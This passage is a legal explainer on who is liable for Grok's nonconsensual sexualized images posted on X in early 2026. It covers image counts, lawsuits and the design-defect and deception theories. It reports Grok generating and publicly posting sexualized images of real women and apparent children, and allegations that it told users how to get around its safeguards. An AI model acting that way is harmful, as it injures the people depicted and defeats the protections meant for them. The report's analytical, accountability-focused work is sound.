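# Who is legally responsible when an image generator posts directly to a social platform

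## What does it mean to connect an image model to a social platform?

An image generator is an AI model that produces a picture from a written request or alters an existing photograph as the request describes. Most people use these models privately, through an app or website, and see the result before deciding whether to share it. A company can also connect an image generator to a social platform, so that a single request both makes a picture and publishes it to an audience. This arrangement is a coupled system.

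The main example is Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, on X (formerly Twitter). In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok's X account posted a very large number of nonconsensual sexualized images, meaning realistic pictures that sexualize real people without their consent. Outside estimates put the number in the millions. Most of the pictures showed women, and some appeared to show children. People shown in the images, a city and several states have since sued. Their suits raise the question of whether connecting the model to the platform was itself a design defect, which no court appears to have answered for Grok as of December 2026.

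Four parties matter in this report. The requester asks the model for an image. The depicted person is shown in the image and might not use the service. The developer builds and runs the model, and the platform operator runs the service where the image appears.

### Four steps, then one

Making and spreading a fake sexualized image of a real person used to take some effort. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study of Grok's public replies on X, break the older process into four steps:

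1. Get a tool that can do it, typically a dedicated "nudifier" app or website, or a model that someone has trained further for the purpose.
2. Find a photograph of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the fake in private.
4. Publish it somewhere else.

Making and sharing a fake image used to take effort at every step. The tool took some technical skill, or at least some searching, and the finished image had to be hosted somewhere. Until it was published, only its maker had seen it. Publishing it was a separate decision, usually made on a service with its own rules about what users could upload.

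On X, where Grok was built into the platform, a user could have someone's photograph altered and published with one reply. The user commented beneath a photograph that the depicted person had posted, tagged @grok and described the change in a few words. Grok's account then posted the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone reading the conversation could see it. According to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), Grok takes roughly three to five seconds to produce up to four images from a written prompt.

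The requester makes one request and cannot see the picture before it is public. The post also comes from an account that is not the requester's, which bears on who counts as the publisher. Someone who used a nudifier app had to upload the result from their own account, even if under a false name, whereas a tagged request on X produced a post from @grok, an account the companies ran.

KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) gives an example from court filings. A woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on January 2, 2026. She alleges that the next day she found Grok had used it to generate an image of her and posted the result publicly. Another plaintiff in the case, who posted a photograph on January 1, alleges at least six altered images over the following two days.

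Fontana and colleagues note from earlier research that people mostly tag Grok to look things up, check facts and argue. A public reply suits a fact-check because everyone who saw the claim can also see the correction. X did not build the public reply for sharing edited photographs of people, and problems arose when Grok posted them the same way.

The standalone Grok app returns its pictures to the person who asked instead of posting them to X. A fourth plaintiff in the case KQED describes alleges that a relative used Grok to make sexualized images of her. Those images never appeared on X, so her claim concerns only what the model would generate. By May 2025, Grok also had a way to deliver a picture on X without showing it to everyone in the conversation. Newcombe, writing for Gizmodo that month, found that Grok usually answered requests to undress someone with a picture in the thread, but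 occasionally with a link to a separate chat that held the image.

### How the features arrived

The link between Grok and X grew over about two years, one feature at a time.

- November 2023: xAI released Grok to subscribers of X's Premium+ plan. Fortune (2023) reported the price, $16 a month, and Musk's remark that live access to X's posts gave Grok a massive advantage over other models.
- August 2024: Grok began to generate images. Michigan Public (2024) found other mainstream generators stricter at the time. ChatGPT, for instance, refused a prompt for a picture of ballot-box stuffing.
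- December 2024: xAI brought a new image model, code-named Aurora, to X and opened Grok to all of the platform's users free of charge.
- March 2025: X's users could tag @grok in a public post and get a public reply. Later that month Social Media Today reported that Grok could edit images from a written description.
- May 2025: Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported that users were replying to women's photographs with the request "remove her clothes" and getting back, in the thread, a picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie. After that report, according to Digital Camera World (2026), Grok began to refuse similar requests.
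- August 4, 2025: xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. In Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the law firm representing the San José plaintiffs alleges that this mode let users create nude or otherwise sexualized images of women.
- December 24, 2025: xAI opened image generation and editing on X to all users, by Berger Montague's account. Musk promoted the editing feature the next day.
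- January 8, 2026: xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported the limit on January 9. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) added that the standalone app still let people generate pictures without a subscription.
- Mid-January 2026: xAI restricted edits that show real people in revealing clothing.

The December change partly made an existing feature easier to find. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) points out that X's mobile app had offered the same editing since at least April 2025, in a menu that appeared only when a user pressed and held a picture. After the change, an "edit image" button appeared on the web version whenever a user moved the mouse over a photograph, whoever had posted it. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit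 Any Image Without Permission* (2025), the person whose picture it was received no notice and could not opt out. Roboin's only suggestion was to ask people, in one's profile, not to edit one's pictures. The button put an editing tool on every picture on the platform, but the tagged reply most clearly removed the separate act of publishing.

The start date of tagged image requests is less clear. Berger Montague's lawyers date them to around August 2024, for premium users, but earlier in the same complaint they describe tagging as added by xAI in December 2025. KQED gives December 2024. None of these dates fits well with xAI's announcements at the time. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), dated December 9, said that the new model could edit pictures supplied by users and that this ability would reach X "soon", which implies that X's users did not have it yet. A few days later xAI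 announced free access for everyone and a Grok button on posts, but did not mention tagging. Around March 7, 2025, heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described tagging as a new option, and Hüseynzadə's *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X* (2026) also dates the feature to March 2025.

Most likely, Grok gained image generation in August 2024, public tagging in March 2025, and tagged edits of other people's photographs by May 2025. In December 2025, the existing feature opened to everyone. This matters for the legal argument because Maiberg's report had publicly described the same misuse more than seven months earlier.

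Accounts of the mid-January restriction also conflict. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, published by DeepLearning.AI, X blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated ones only where they were illegal. Berger Montague, whose complaint dates the announcement to January 15, alleges that the limit on edits applied only in some places, such as the United Kingdom, and changed nothing in the United States.

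### Who ran the model and who ran the platform

Musk bought Twitter for about $44 billion in late 2022, founded xAI in March 2023 and renamed Twitter X that July. xAI and X were separate companies when Grok came out in November 2023 (DW, *Musk to integrate xAI startup with social media platform X*). On March 28, 2025, xAI acquired X Corp., which operates the platform, in an all-stock deal worth approximately $33 billion. So when the flood of images came, the developer, xAI, owned the platform operator outright.

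The names have changed several times since. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced in February 2026 that it had bought xAI (O'Brien, 2026). By July, xAI had been renamed SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026). In October, Musk said the business would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026). When Oregon sued on November 23, the defendants included SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., X Corp. and SpaceX itself. Grok's developer is the same business under each of its names, and xAI is still the most familiar.

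A parent company and its subsidiary remain separate legal persons, and each is generally responsible for its own conduct, so a plaintiff has to say what each of them did. Berger Montague's complaint is against xAI alone and alleges that xAI's employees in California managed Grok's integration with X. Baltimore's lawyers also named X Corp., alleging that it promoted Grok to its users, hosted the pictures and provided the technical infrastructure. If X had licensed a model from an unrelated developer, there would be a real dispute about which company decided to connect the two, but in December 2025 one corporate group controlled both Grok and X.

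In *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), a company spokesperson blames the people who tried to make such material. The spokesperson said they had deliberately violated the terms of service and worked to get around its safeguards, and that the company had acted promptly to tighten the safeguards.

### The legal terms

Most claims by depicted people are tort claims. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay compensation. Tort claims don't require an agreement between the parties, so someone whose face appears on X may have a claim even if they never signed up.

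Negligence is the most common tort. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused the harm. The court examines the company's conduct, including what it knew, what it could have foreseen, and what precautions it skipped.

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product has to compensate the people the defect injures, even if it took every possible care. Courts examine the product rather than the company's behavior. The rule developed around physical goods such as cars and machines, and whether an image generator on a website counts as a "product" is open to dispute.

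American law recognizes three kinds of product defect. In a manufacturing defect, one unit departs from its design, like a bicycle that leaves the factory with a cracked fork. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to give instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If a glitch had caused Grok to post a single picture against its settings, the case would resemble a manufacturing defect. Failing to tell users what strangers could do to their photographs could lead to a warning claim. If a system publishes whatever it generates because its builders planned it that way, the question is whether the design is defective. Courts judge designs mainly by two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it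 is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer alternative.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the Restatements, summaries of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private group of judges, professors and lawyers. The second Restatement of Torts, whose relevant volume appeared in 1965, spread strict liability for defective products across the country. The third, whose volume on products appeared in 1998, set out the three kinds of defect and centered design cases on a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. A Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it. Product law is mostly state law, and states have adopted different rules from the two Restatements, so the same facts can lead to different results from state to state.

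Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided.

Nearly everything on the public record about the inner workings of Grok's safeguards comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. A complaint gives the plaintiff's version of events before anyone has tested it, so its contents are allegations. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge end the case before the two sides exchange evidence. In deciding the motion, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. A plaintiff who survives the motion can continue the case but still has to prove that the product was defective.

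## How much harm did the public posting link add?

Grok filled X with sexualized images because its model would generate them and its reply function published whatever the model made. Anyone who claims that the link between the two was defective has to separate these causes, since a permissive model would have done some of the harm without it. Nobody has measured how much harm each caused, but reporters and researchers have counted the images Grok posted, and their counts support some inferences about the link.

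### The January counts

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, and estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The total came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. For the estimate, the reporters ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

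The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, published a higher estimate the same day. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the Center used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted publicly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million. The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

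The 65% figure depends heavily on the Center's definition, while sampling error barely affects it. The Center counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include the picture of himself in a bikini that Musk asked Grok for on December 31. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily noted that the Center did not say how many of the people pictured had consented. The Times's lower share covers only women, so the two estimates are compatible.

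News reports disagree about the dates the Center's estimate covers. Conger and colleagues give December 29 to January 8, which is eleven days, while Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the period ended on January 9. The Center's rate of about 190 sexualized images a minute fits eleven days. Over the Times's nine-day period, which began on December 31, three million images would be more than 230 a minute.

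Two smaller analyses also found sexualized images on a large scale. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, studied over 20,000 images and 50,000 requests, using data public as of January 2. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. It also found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok came from someone other than the original poster. This is indirect evidence about consent, because the original poster may not be the person depicted.

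Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". According to TechSpot, the other leading websites for such content averaged 79 an hour combined, so Grok's rate was about 85 times theirs. This comparison with public sites is a poor guide to total production, because outsiders can't easily count the images that private nudifier apps make.

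### Why the surge doesn't measure the link

According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before December 31 and about fourteen times as many in the next nine. The public posting link does not explain the jump well, since it had already been there for months. Opening image editing to everyone on December 24 does not explain it well either, since seven of the nine quieter days fell on or after that date. The Times dates the surge in interest to Musk's bikini picture.

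So the link alone did not produce millions of images, but it may have helped the trend to spread. Anyone reading a thread could see the request and the result, and could copy the wording under another photograph, which a private tool would not have allowed. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it against the simpler one that Musk's post reached a huge audience.

The drop in January is also hard to interpret, because the paywall changed who could request images but Grok still published the results for those who paid. The number of images fell sharply after the paywall began on January 8. Berger Montague's lawyers allege that requests did not slow down, citing an estimate of 1,500 deepfakes an hour on January 9. That is less than a quarter of Oh's hourly figure, so if the two estimates count roughly the same thing, output had slowed a lot.

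Some public images also stayed up. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible, Engadget reported, and some pictures could still be reached through a direct web address after they were removed from X.

### The Delft study

The most careful measurement, by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, covers a later period. X had refused them research access in late 2025, so they set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times each day and saved the latest conversations, about twenty at a time. Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, they collected 2 million conversations. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

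An open-source AI model, Qwen3.5, then checked whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both conditions. One annotator reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations the team could analyze. Excluding the 57 confirmed cases in which the requester claimed to be the depicted person leaves 1,469, or 2.94%. Neither figure measures how many requests lacked consent, because requesters may lie about being the person depicted or have permission to request an image of someone else.

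The labels probably miss some cases because the study counts only explicit requests, while many users sexualized a photograph through small edits that each looked harmless. When three of the researchers independently labeled 200 conversations, their agreement was substantial but incomplete. They differed over whether a picture was intimate and whether it showed a real person.

The researchers also used the 200 conversations to test the AI model, which appeared to miss very few real cases. But they had chosen 100 conversations that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not, whereas it flagged only about one in twenty of the full set. If it missed just one real case in every hundred conversations it did not flag, that would add more than 450 to the 1,526, and the true share could be nearer 4% than 3%.

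Of the confirmed conversations, 86% targeted a single person. A model labeled about 81% of the people targeted as feminine in appearance and nearly a quarter as private individuals, but its labels for public roles were right only about half the time when the researchers checked them.

The Center's 65% figure for January and the Delft team's 3% figure for March measure different things, so they don't show that sexualized images fell as a share of Grok's output. The Center counted images that looked sexualized, regardless of who had requested them or whom they showed. The Delft team counted conversations in which a user explicitly requested the sexualization of a real person and received it. A realistic picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit could count for the Center but not for Delft.

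By February, the paywall and the limits on edits of real people were also in force. The 50,041 exclude conversations in which Grok refused and made no picture, so the 3% does not measure how often Grok complied. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the share rose or fell. They also did not know what fraction of all Grok conversations they had captured, so they could not estimate a total.

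The study does show that Grok's account kept publishing nonconsensual sexualized images for more than a month after the restrictions. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits and rose slightly above 6% on one day. A small group of repeat requesters accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases.

### A permissive model without a public link

An image generator that posts directly to a social platform can cause harm because it complies with abusive requests or because it publishes the results immediately. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations.

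| | Result goes public at once | Result goes only to the requester |
|---|---|---|
| **Model usually complies** | Grok's replies on X, late December 2025 to early January 2026 | The phone app in the Tennessee case; the standalone Grok app |
| **Model usually refuses** | Grok's replies on X after mid-January 2026, with gaps | Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, tested in July 2026 |

The entries in the bottom row are approximate. After the January restrictions, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that when NPR later tried the prompt "put her in a bikini" on several chatbots, Google's and OpenAI's refused, and a free version of Grok returned an error in loading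 images. A single prompt is weak evidence of how a chatbot's refusal policy works.

The Tennessee case shows how much damage a permissive model can do without a public link. Three teenagers sued xAI in March 2026, and this account comes from their class action complaint. A friend whom one of them trusted with photographs of herself used a phone app to turn ordinary pictures of her, including one from a school Homecoming and a yearbook portrait, into sexually explicit images and a video. He uploaded the files to Discord, a chat platform, where his server also held images of at least 18 other girls, many of them from her school. He traded the material for sexual images of other children in Telegram group chats with hundreds of members, and also used the file-sharing service Mega.

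In this account, the man made the files in private and then distributed them himself; no AI system posted anything. The first girl found out on December 6, 2025, when an anonymous Instagram user messaged her. The other two learned from investigators in February, after police had arrested him and searched his phone.

It is less certain which company's model made the pictures. In March the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that the app ran on Grok through xAI's servers. WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, reported that the man had used neither the Grok chatbot nor X. In July the lawyers added an allegation that the app relied on tools from Stability AI, whose image models anyone can download and modify. The case belongs in the same cell of the table whichever model the app used, because the app returned its output only to the man.

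Two women who joined the suit in July allege similar harm from Grok itself. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing them, alleges that a stepfather used Grok to make roughly 7,000 explicit images from a photograph of one of them at age 11, and that a classmate's adult relative used it on the other's eighth-grade graduation picture. Both men allegedly passed the images to other abusers. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the stepfather allegedly chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If that is true, public posting was not his reason for choosing it.

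The private route may also have produced worse material. The Tennessee plaintiffs' lawyers cite a January WIRED report that pictures made in the standalone app were far more explicit than those on X. A researcher who reviewed 800 archived links to the app's output found that slightly under 10% appeared to show child sexual abuse, while the Center found sexualized images of children in about 0.5% of its sample from X. The gap could be much smaller than it looks, because the 800 links were not a random sample and the two categories differ. Removing the public link would still have done nothing about the images made in the app.

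### Estimating the link's share

The harm the link added is the difference between what happened on X and what would have happened if Grok had returned each picture privately and left the requester to post it. Some requesters would have posted them. People were uploading this kind of material by hand well before Grok could make it. Berger Montague's lawyers cite an NBC News review from June 2023 that found pornographic deepfakes of TikTok users on X, including a clip with more than 21 million views.

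The answer depends mostly on how many of the images requesters would have posted themselves without the link. If they would have posted one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million images, the link added about 1.6 million public images. If they would have posted half, it added 900,000. No published study of Grok gives the real fraction. Without the link, people might also have made fewer requests, since some presumably wanted the picture to appear under the woman's own photograph, where she and her followers would see it.

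A count of posts is also a crude measure of harm. The Tennessee files reached a few hundred strangers at first, and the girls cannot get them back. A bikini edit on X might reach fewer people or many more, and those people are more likely to know the person depicted. The link made exposure immediate, but it also let outsiders see and count the posts. The table's private column has no equivalent of the January estimates.

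xAI probably created the best available comparison in mid-January, when it restricted Grok's account on X but let the app and website keep making sexual images in private. If requesters moved to the app, the restriction mainly reduced publication. If most gave up, many of the images had existed only because asking in public was so easy. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but xAI's records of requests on X and in the app could show it, and plaintiffs could seek those records if a case survives a motion to dismiss.

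## Who has been sued over Grok's images, and on what grounds?

By early December 2026, people depicted in Grok's images, one city and two states had brought about a dozen suits. All were against xAI, and some were also against its sister companies. In the rulings reported so far, courts have decided where a case will be heard, whether it should wait for criminal proceedings, and whether its plaintiffs may stay anonymous. No court is known to have ruled on a motion to dismiss or on whether Grok's design was defective.

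The people depicted mostly argue that xAI carelessly built an unsafe product. The city and the states argue that the companies falsely told consumers their services were safe.

| Who sued | When and where | Defendants | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Clair | January 2026, federal court in New York | X.AI Holdings Corp. | Judge ordered a move to Texas; she asked an appeals court to stop it |
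| Four depicted people | January 23, federal court in San José | X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC | Judge refused in September to pause or move the case |
| Three Tennessee teenagers, later joined by two women | March 16, federal court in San José | X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC; Stability AI since July | Plaintiffs amended their complaint in July |
| Baltimore | March 24, Baltimore's circuit court | X Corp., X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC, SpaceX | City filed its complaint |
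| Families in Arkansas | July and August, federal courts in Arkansas | xAI; in at least one suit, also X Corp. | Families filed their complaints |
| An abuse survivor, for a proposed class | August, federal court in California | xAI | Plaintiff filed the complaint |
| Virginia and Oregon, separately | November 23; Virginia's suit is in state court in Richmond | SpaceX, X Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence | States filed their complaints |

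### What the depicted people claim

Berger Montague's lawyers set out the design theory in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), the San José case about images that Grok posted on X. The woman who filed it wants to represent everyone in the country whom Grok depicted in a sexualized image without consent, and three more plaintiffs have since joined her. According to Watwe's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, her claims include design defect, manufacturing defect, negligence, defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public). She also sued over the use of her likeness and under California's Unfair Competition Law.

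The manufacturing-defect claim fits poorly because her lawyers allege that xAI intended Grok to behave this way. They quote xAI's published instructions to the model, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless told otherwise. The design claim is also better suited to a class action, where one plaintiff can represent thousands only if their cases share important questions. Everyone in the class was exposed to the same design, but consent and distress vary from person to person.

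To show that Grok lacked ordinary protections, the lawyers describe five safeguards that they say other developers use:

- removing sexual material from the training data
- hiring outside testers to try to get around the safeguards before release
- screening users' requests
- instructing the model not to sexualize real people
- having software check each picture before anyone sees it

All five items on the lawyers' list affect what Grok will generate. The lawyers also object to the public posting and stress that Grok itself put the pictures on X, but they don't list a separate posting step. So a jury could decide this case by finding the model's filters inadequate, without deciding whether connecting the model to the platform was a defect.

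The Tennessee teenagers' lawyers pleaded thirteen counts in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026). Two allege design defect, one in strict liability and one in negligence. Three others allege that xAI itself produced, distributed and possessed child sexual abuse material. These rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets people sue over certain sexual crimes committed against them as minors and collect either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The Masha's Law counts do not require Grok to be a product or its design to be defective, but the teenagers would have to prove that xAI acted knowingly, which strict liability does not require. Adults in the other San José case have no such claim for pictures made from their adult photographs.

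The teenagers' lawyers also object to xAI licensing its model to outside app makers, often based abroad, calling this an attempt to outsource liability. In July they added Stability AI as a defendant. According to CyberScoop, they allege that it released the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight (downloadable) image model, knowing that the training data contained child sexual abuse material. The claim against Stability AI concerns only how it built and released a model, not posting images.

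Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, filed in August. The plaintiff alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it generates, which helps it generate more. If she can prove that, xAI will find it harder to argue that the images are purely its users' work.

Families have also sued individually. On August 14, Potts Law Firm (2026) announced its fourth suit against xAI, on behalf of a 16-year-old boy in Arkansas. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), a brief defending a state ban on nudification tools, mentions a suit by a British lawmaker who had criticized Musk. Grok users allegedly made images that showed her being drugged before a sexual assault. The brief adds that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other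 legal claims.

### Which companies are defendants

Every plaintiff sued xAI, which develops Grok, but many did not sue X Corp., which operates the platform. Neither group of plaintiffs in San José sued X Corp., even though one of the two cases is about pictures that appeared on X. Section 230 may be one reason, since it more clearly protects a service that hosts posts than a company whose model makes the pictures. X's terms of service, which require users to sue in Texas, may be another. Leaving out X Corp. may not hurt the plaintiffs much if they can prove that xAI's staff managed Grok's integration with X. One Arkansas family sued both companies, according to Potts Law Firm.

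The governments sued the whole corporate group. Baltimore named X Corp., both xAI companies and SpaceX in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), and the two states also sued the developer, the platform operator and the parent. X Corp. is essential to the governments' theory because X made some of the promises they say were false.

SpaceX is harder to hold responsible for what happened in January, because it did not announce its purchase of xAI until the next month. Baltimore's lawyers allege that Musk had a controlling interest in both X Corp. and SpaceX throughout. That may not be enough, since two companies with the same controlling shareholder are still legally separate. The states have a better argument about later conduct. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports their allegations that Grok can still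 make such images and gives users instructions for getting around its safeguards.

In the known cases, people depicted in the images have sued the companies, which can pay, rather than the users who requested the images. Police have arrested some of the men accused of making the images, and xAI has itself sued users. None of the depicted people is known to have sued Apple or Google, whose app stores distribute Grok. Musk is not a defendant in the San José case about images on X.

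### The dispute over Texas

So far, the parties have fought mostly over where the cases will be heard. Since November 2024, X has required its users to bring claims "exclusively" in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas or in the state courts of Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth. An Alabama federal court quoted this requirement in *Williams v. X Corp* (2025), an unrelated case. X's headquarters in Bastrop is outside the Northern District. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X was "doing a form of judge shopping".

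A transfer could also change which state's law applies. When one federal court transfers a case to another, the new court normally uses the same state's law that the first would have used. In Atlantic Marine (2013), the Supreme Court made an exception for plaintiffs who ignored a valid forum clause, a contract term that fixes where disputes must be heard. In those cases, the new court follows its own rules for choosing which state's law governs. States differ on how to prove a design defect, so a plaintiff sent to Texas might have to meet a different test.

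St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January, alleging that Grok allowed users to create and post nude pictures of her. A New York judge ordered the case moved to Texas, and St. Clair petitioned the federal appeals court in New York for a writ of mandamus, a rarely granted order that corrects a lower court. According to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026), the judge refused in July to put the move on hold because St. Clair had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed. The ruling did not decide her claims about Grok.

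xAI has also sued her in Texas for bringing the New York case, which it calls a breach of its terms of service. Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) reports that in April she asked the Texas court to throw that suit out, calling it "jurisdictional bullying".

In the San José case, xAI argued that the three plaintiffs with X accounts had agreed to the clause. It said each had clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and had kept using X through June. Berger Montague's lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not shown which plaintiff saw which. They added that one plaintiff had joined in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later revisions. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to use X.

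xAI also asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. He refused both requests in September, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. On July 30 the court had already let the plaintiffs stay anonymous. Internet Cases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous* gives one of its reasons, that xAI's technology could generate more deepfakes of them if their names became known.

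Other California judges have disagreed about similar clauses. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* describes a privacy suit in which Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that a Grok user lacked reasonably conspicuous notice of xAI's terms. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), a judge sent a case against X Corp. to Texas, following an earlier decision about X's terms. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the two companies had different terms and the plaintiff in *Trupia* never opposed the transfer. According to KQED, xAI says three judges in the district have enforced X's clause.

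The clause most affects people who posted their own photographs on X, because xAI can argue that they agreed to sue in Texas when they opened their accounts. Someone who never joined X, and whose picture another person uploaded, did not agree to the clause.

### Why the governments plead deception

Baltimore sued under its Consumer Protection Ordinance. Its lawyers point to X's rules, which prohibit nonconsensual sexual content and the sexual exploitation of children, and to xAI's policy against sexualized depictions of real people and minors. They allege that these assurances were false because Grok itself made and distributed such images. They also allege that Baltimore's residents were harmed as consumers, because they saw the images in their feeds and posted photographs without knowing that Grok might turn them into sexual deepfakes.

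A deception claim depends on whether what a company told consumers matched what it did, so the plaintiff does not have to prove a product defect. If xAI had promised that no such picture could ever appear, that promise would have misled people even if Grok's safeguards were as good as anyone could build. If xAI had built no safeguards and told everyone so, the design could be defective, but the deception claim would be weak. A government pleading deception can therefore avoid arguing over whether an image generator is a product or whether a safer design was available.

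The weakness is that a rule against something does not promise that it will never happen. Most platforms ban fraud, for example, and everyone knows some still gets through. Baltimore's lawyers have a good answer, which is that the companies were breaking their own rules. A reader might expect X to miss some banned posts by strangers, but would hardly expect such posts from an account the companies run.

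Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls the two November cases the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), part of Virginia's case is an allegation that X made false or misleading statements in January about changes meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. The state's lawyers say users could still make such images in Grok's standalone app and on its website. If X's statements covered only Grok's account on X, images made in the app would not make them false. The Delft team found that the account was still publishing nonconsensual sexualized images in February and March, which is better evidence for Virginia, though its strength also depends on exactly what X promised.

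Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, with the number to be proved at trial. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If a court counted one for each of a million account holders, the penalty would be $2.5 billion, but if it counted each misleading statement, the penalty might be a few thousand dollars. The states also want the companies to give up their profits from the alleged practices, and they want court orders to stop those practices. The people in the pictures would not necessarily receive any of the money. In the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Jones says the suit seeks justice for the millions of Virginians with X accounts, which does not include people in the pictures who never joined X.

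The states still use facts about Grok's design, mainly to show that the companies knew what they were selling. Virginia's lawyers cite published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Both states' complaints rely heavily on news reports, so they provide little independent support for what reporters had already found.

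Besides its claim about false statements, Oregon alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unconscionable practice, meaning one so unfair that the law forbids it even if nobody was misled. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, as saying that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". This allegation resembles a design-defect claim, but without the tort tests for defect. Oregon's statute gives examples of unconscionable tactics that involve taking advantage of a customer, such as exploiting the customer's ignorance. The list is open-ended, but the companies can argue that the statute does not protect a depicted person who was never their customer.

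## Is an image generator on a social platform a product in law?

Oregon's consumer statute may not protect someone who was never a customer, but product liability law often does, because most states let bystanders sue over a defective product. To use strict liability, a person shown in an image has to prove that Grok is a product, and xAI can answer that Grok is a service or that its pictures are speech. Plaintiffs who lose that argument can still sue for ordinary negligence, but they have to prove the company was careless.

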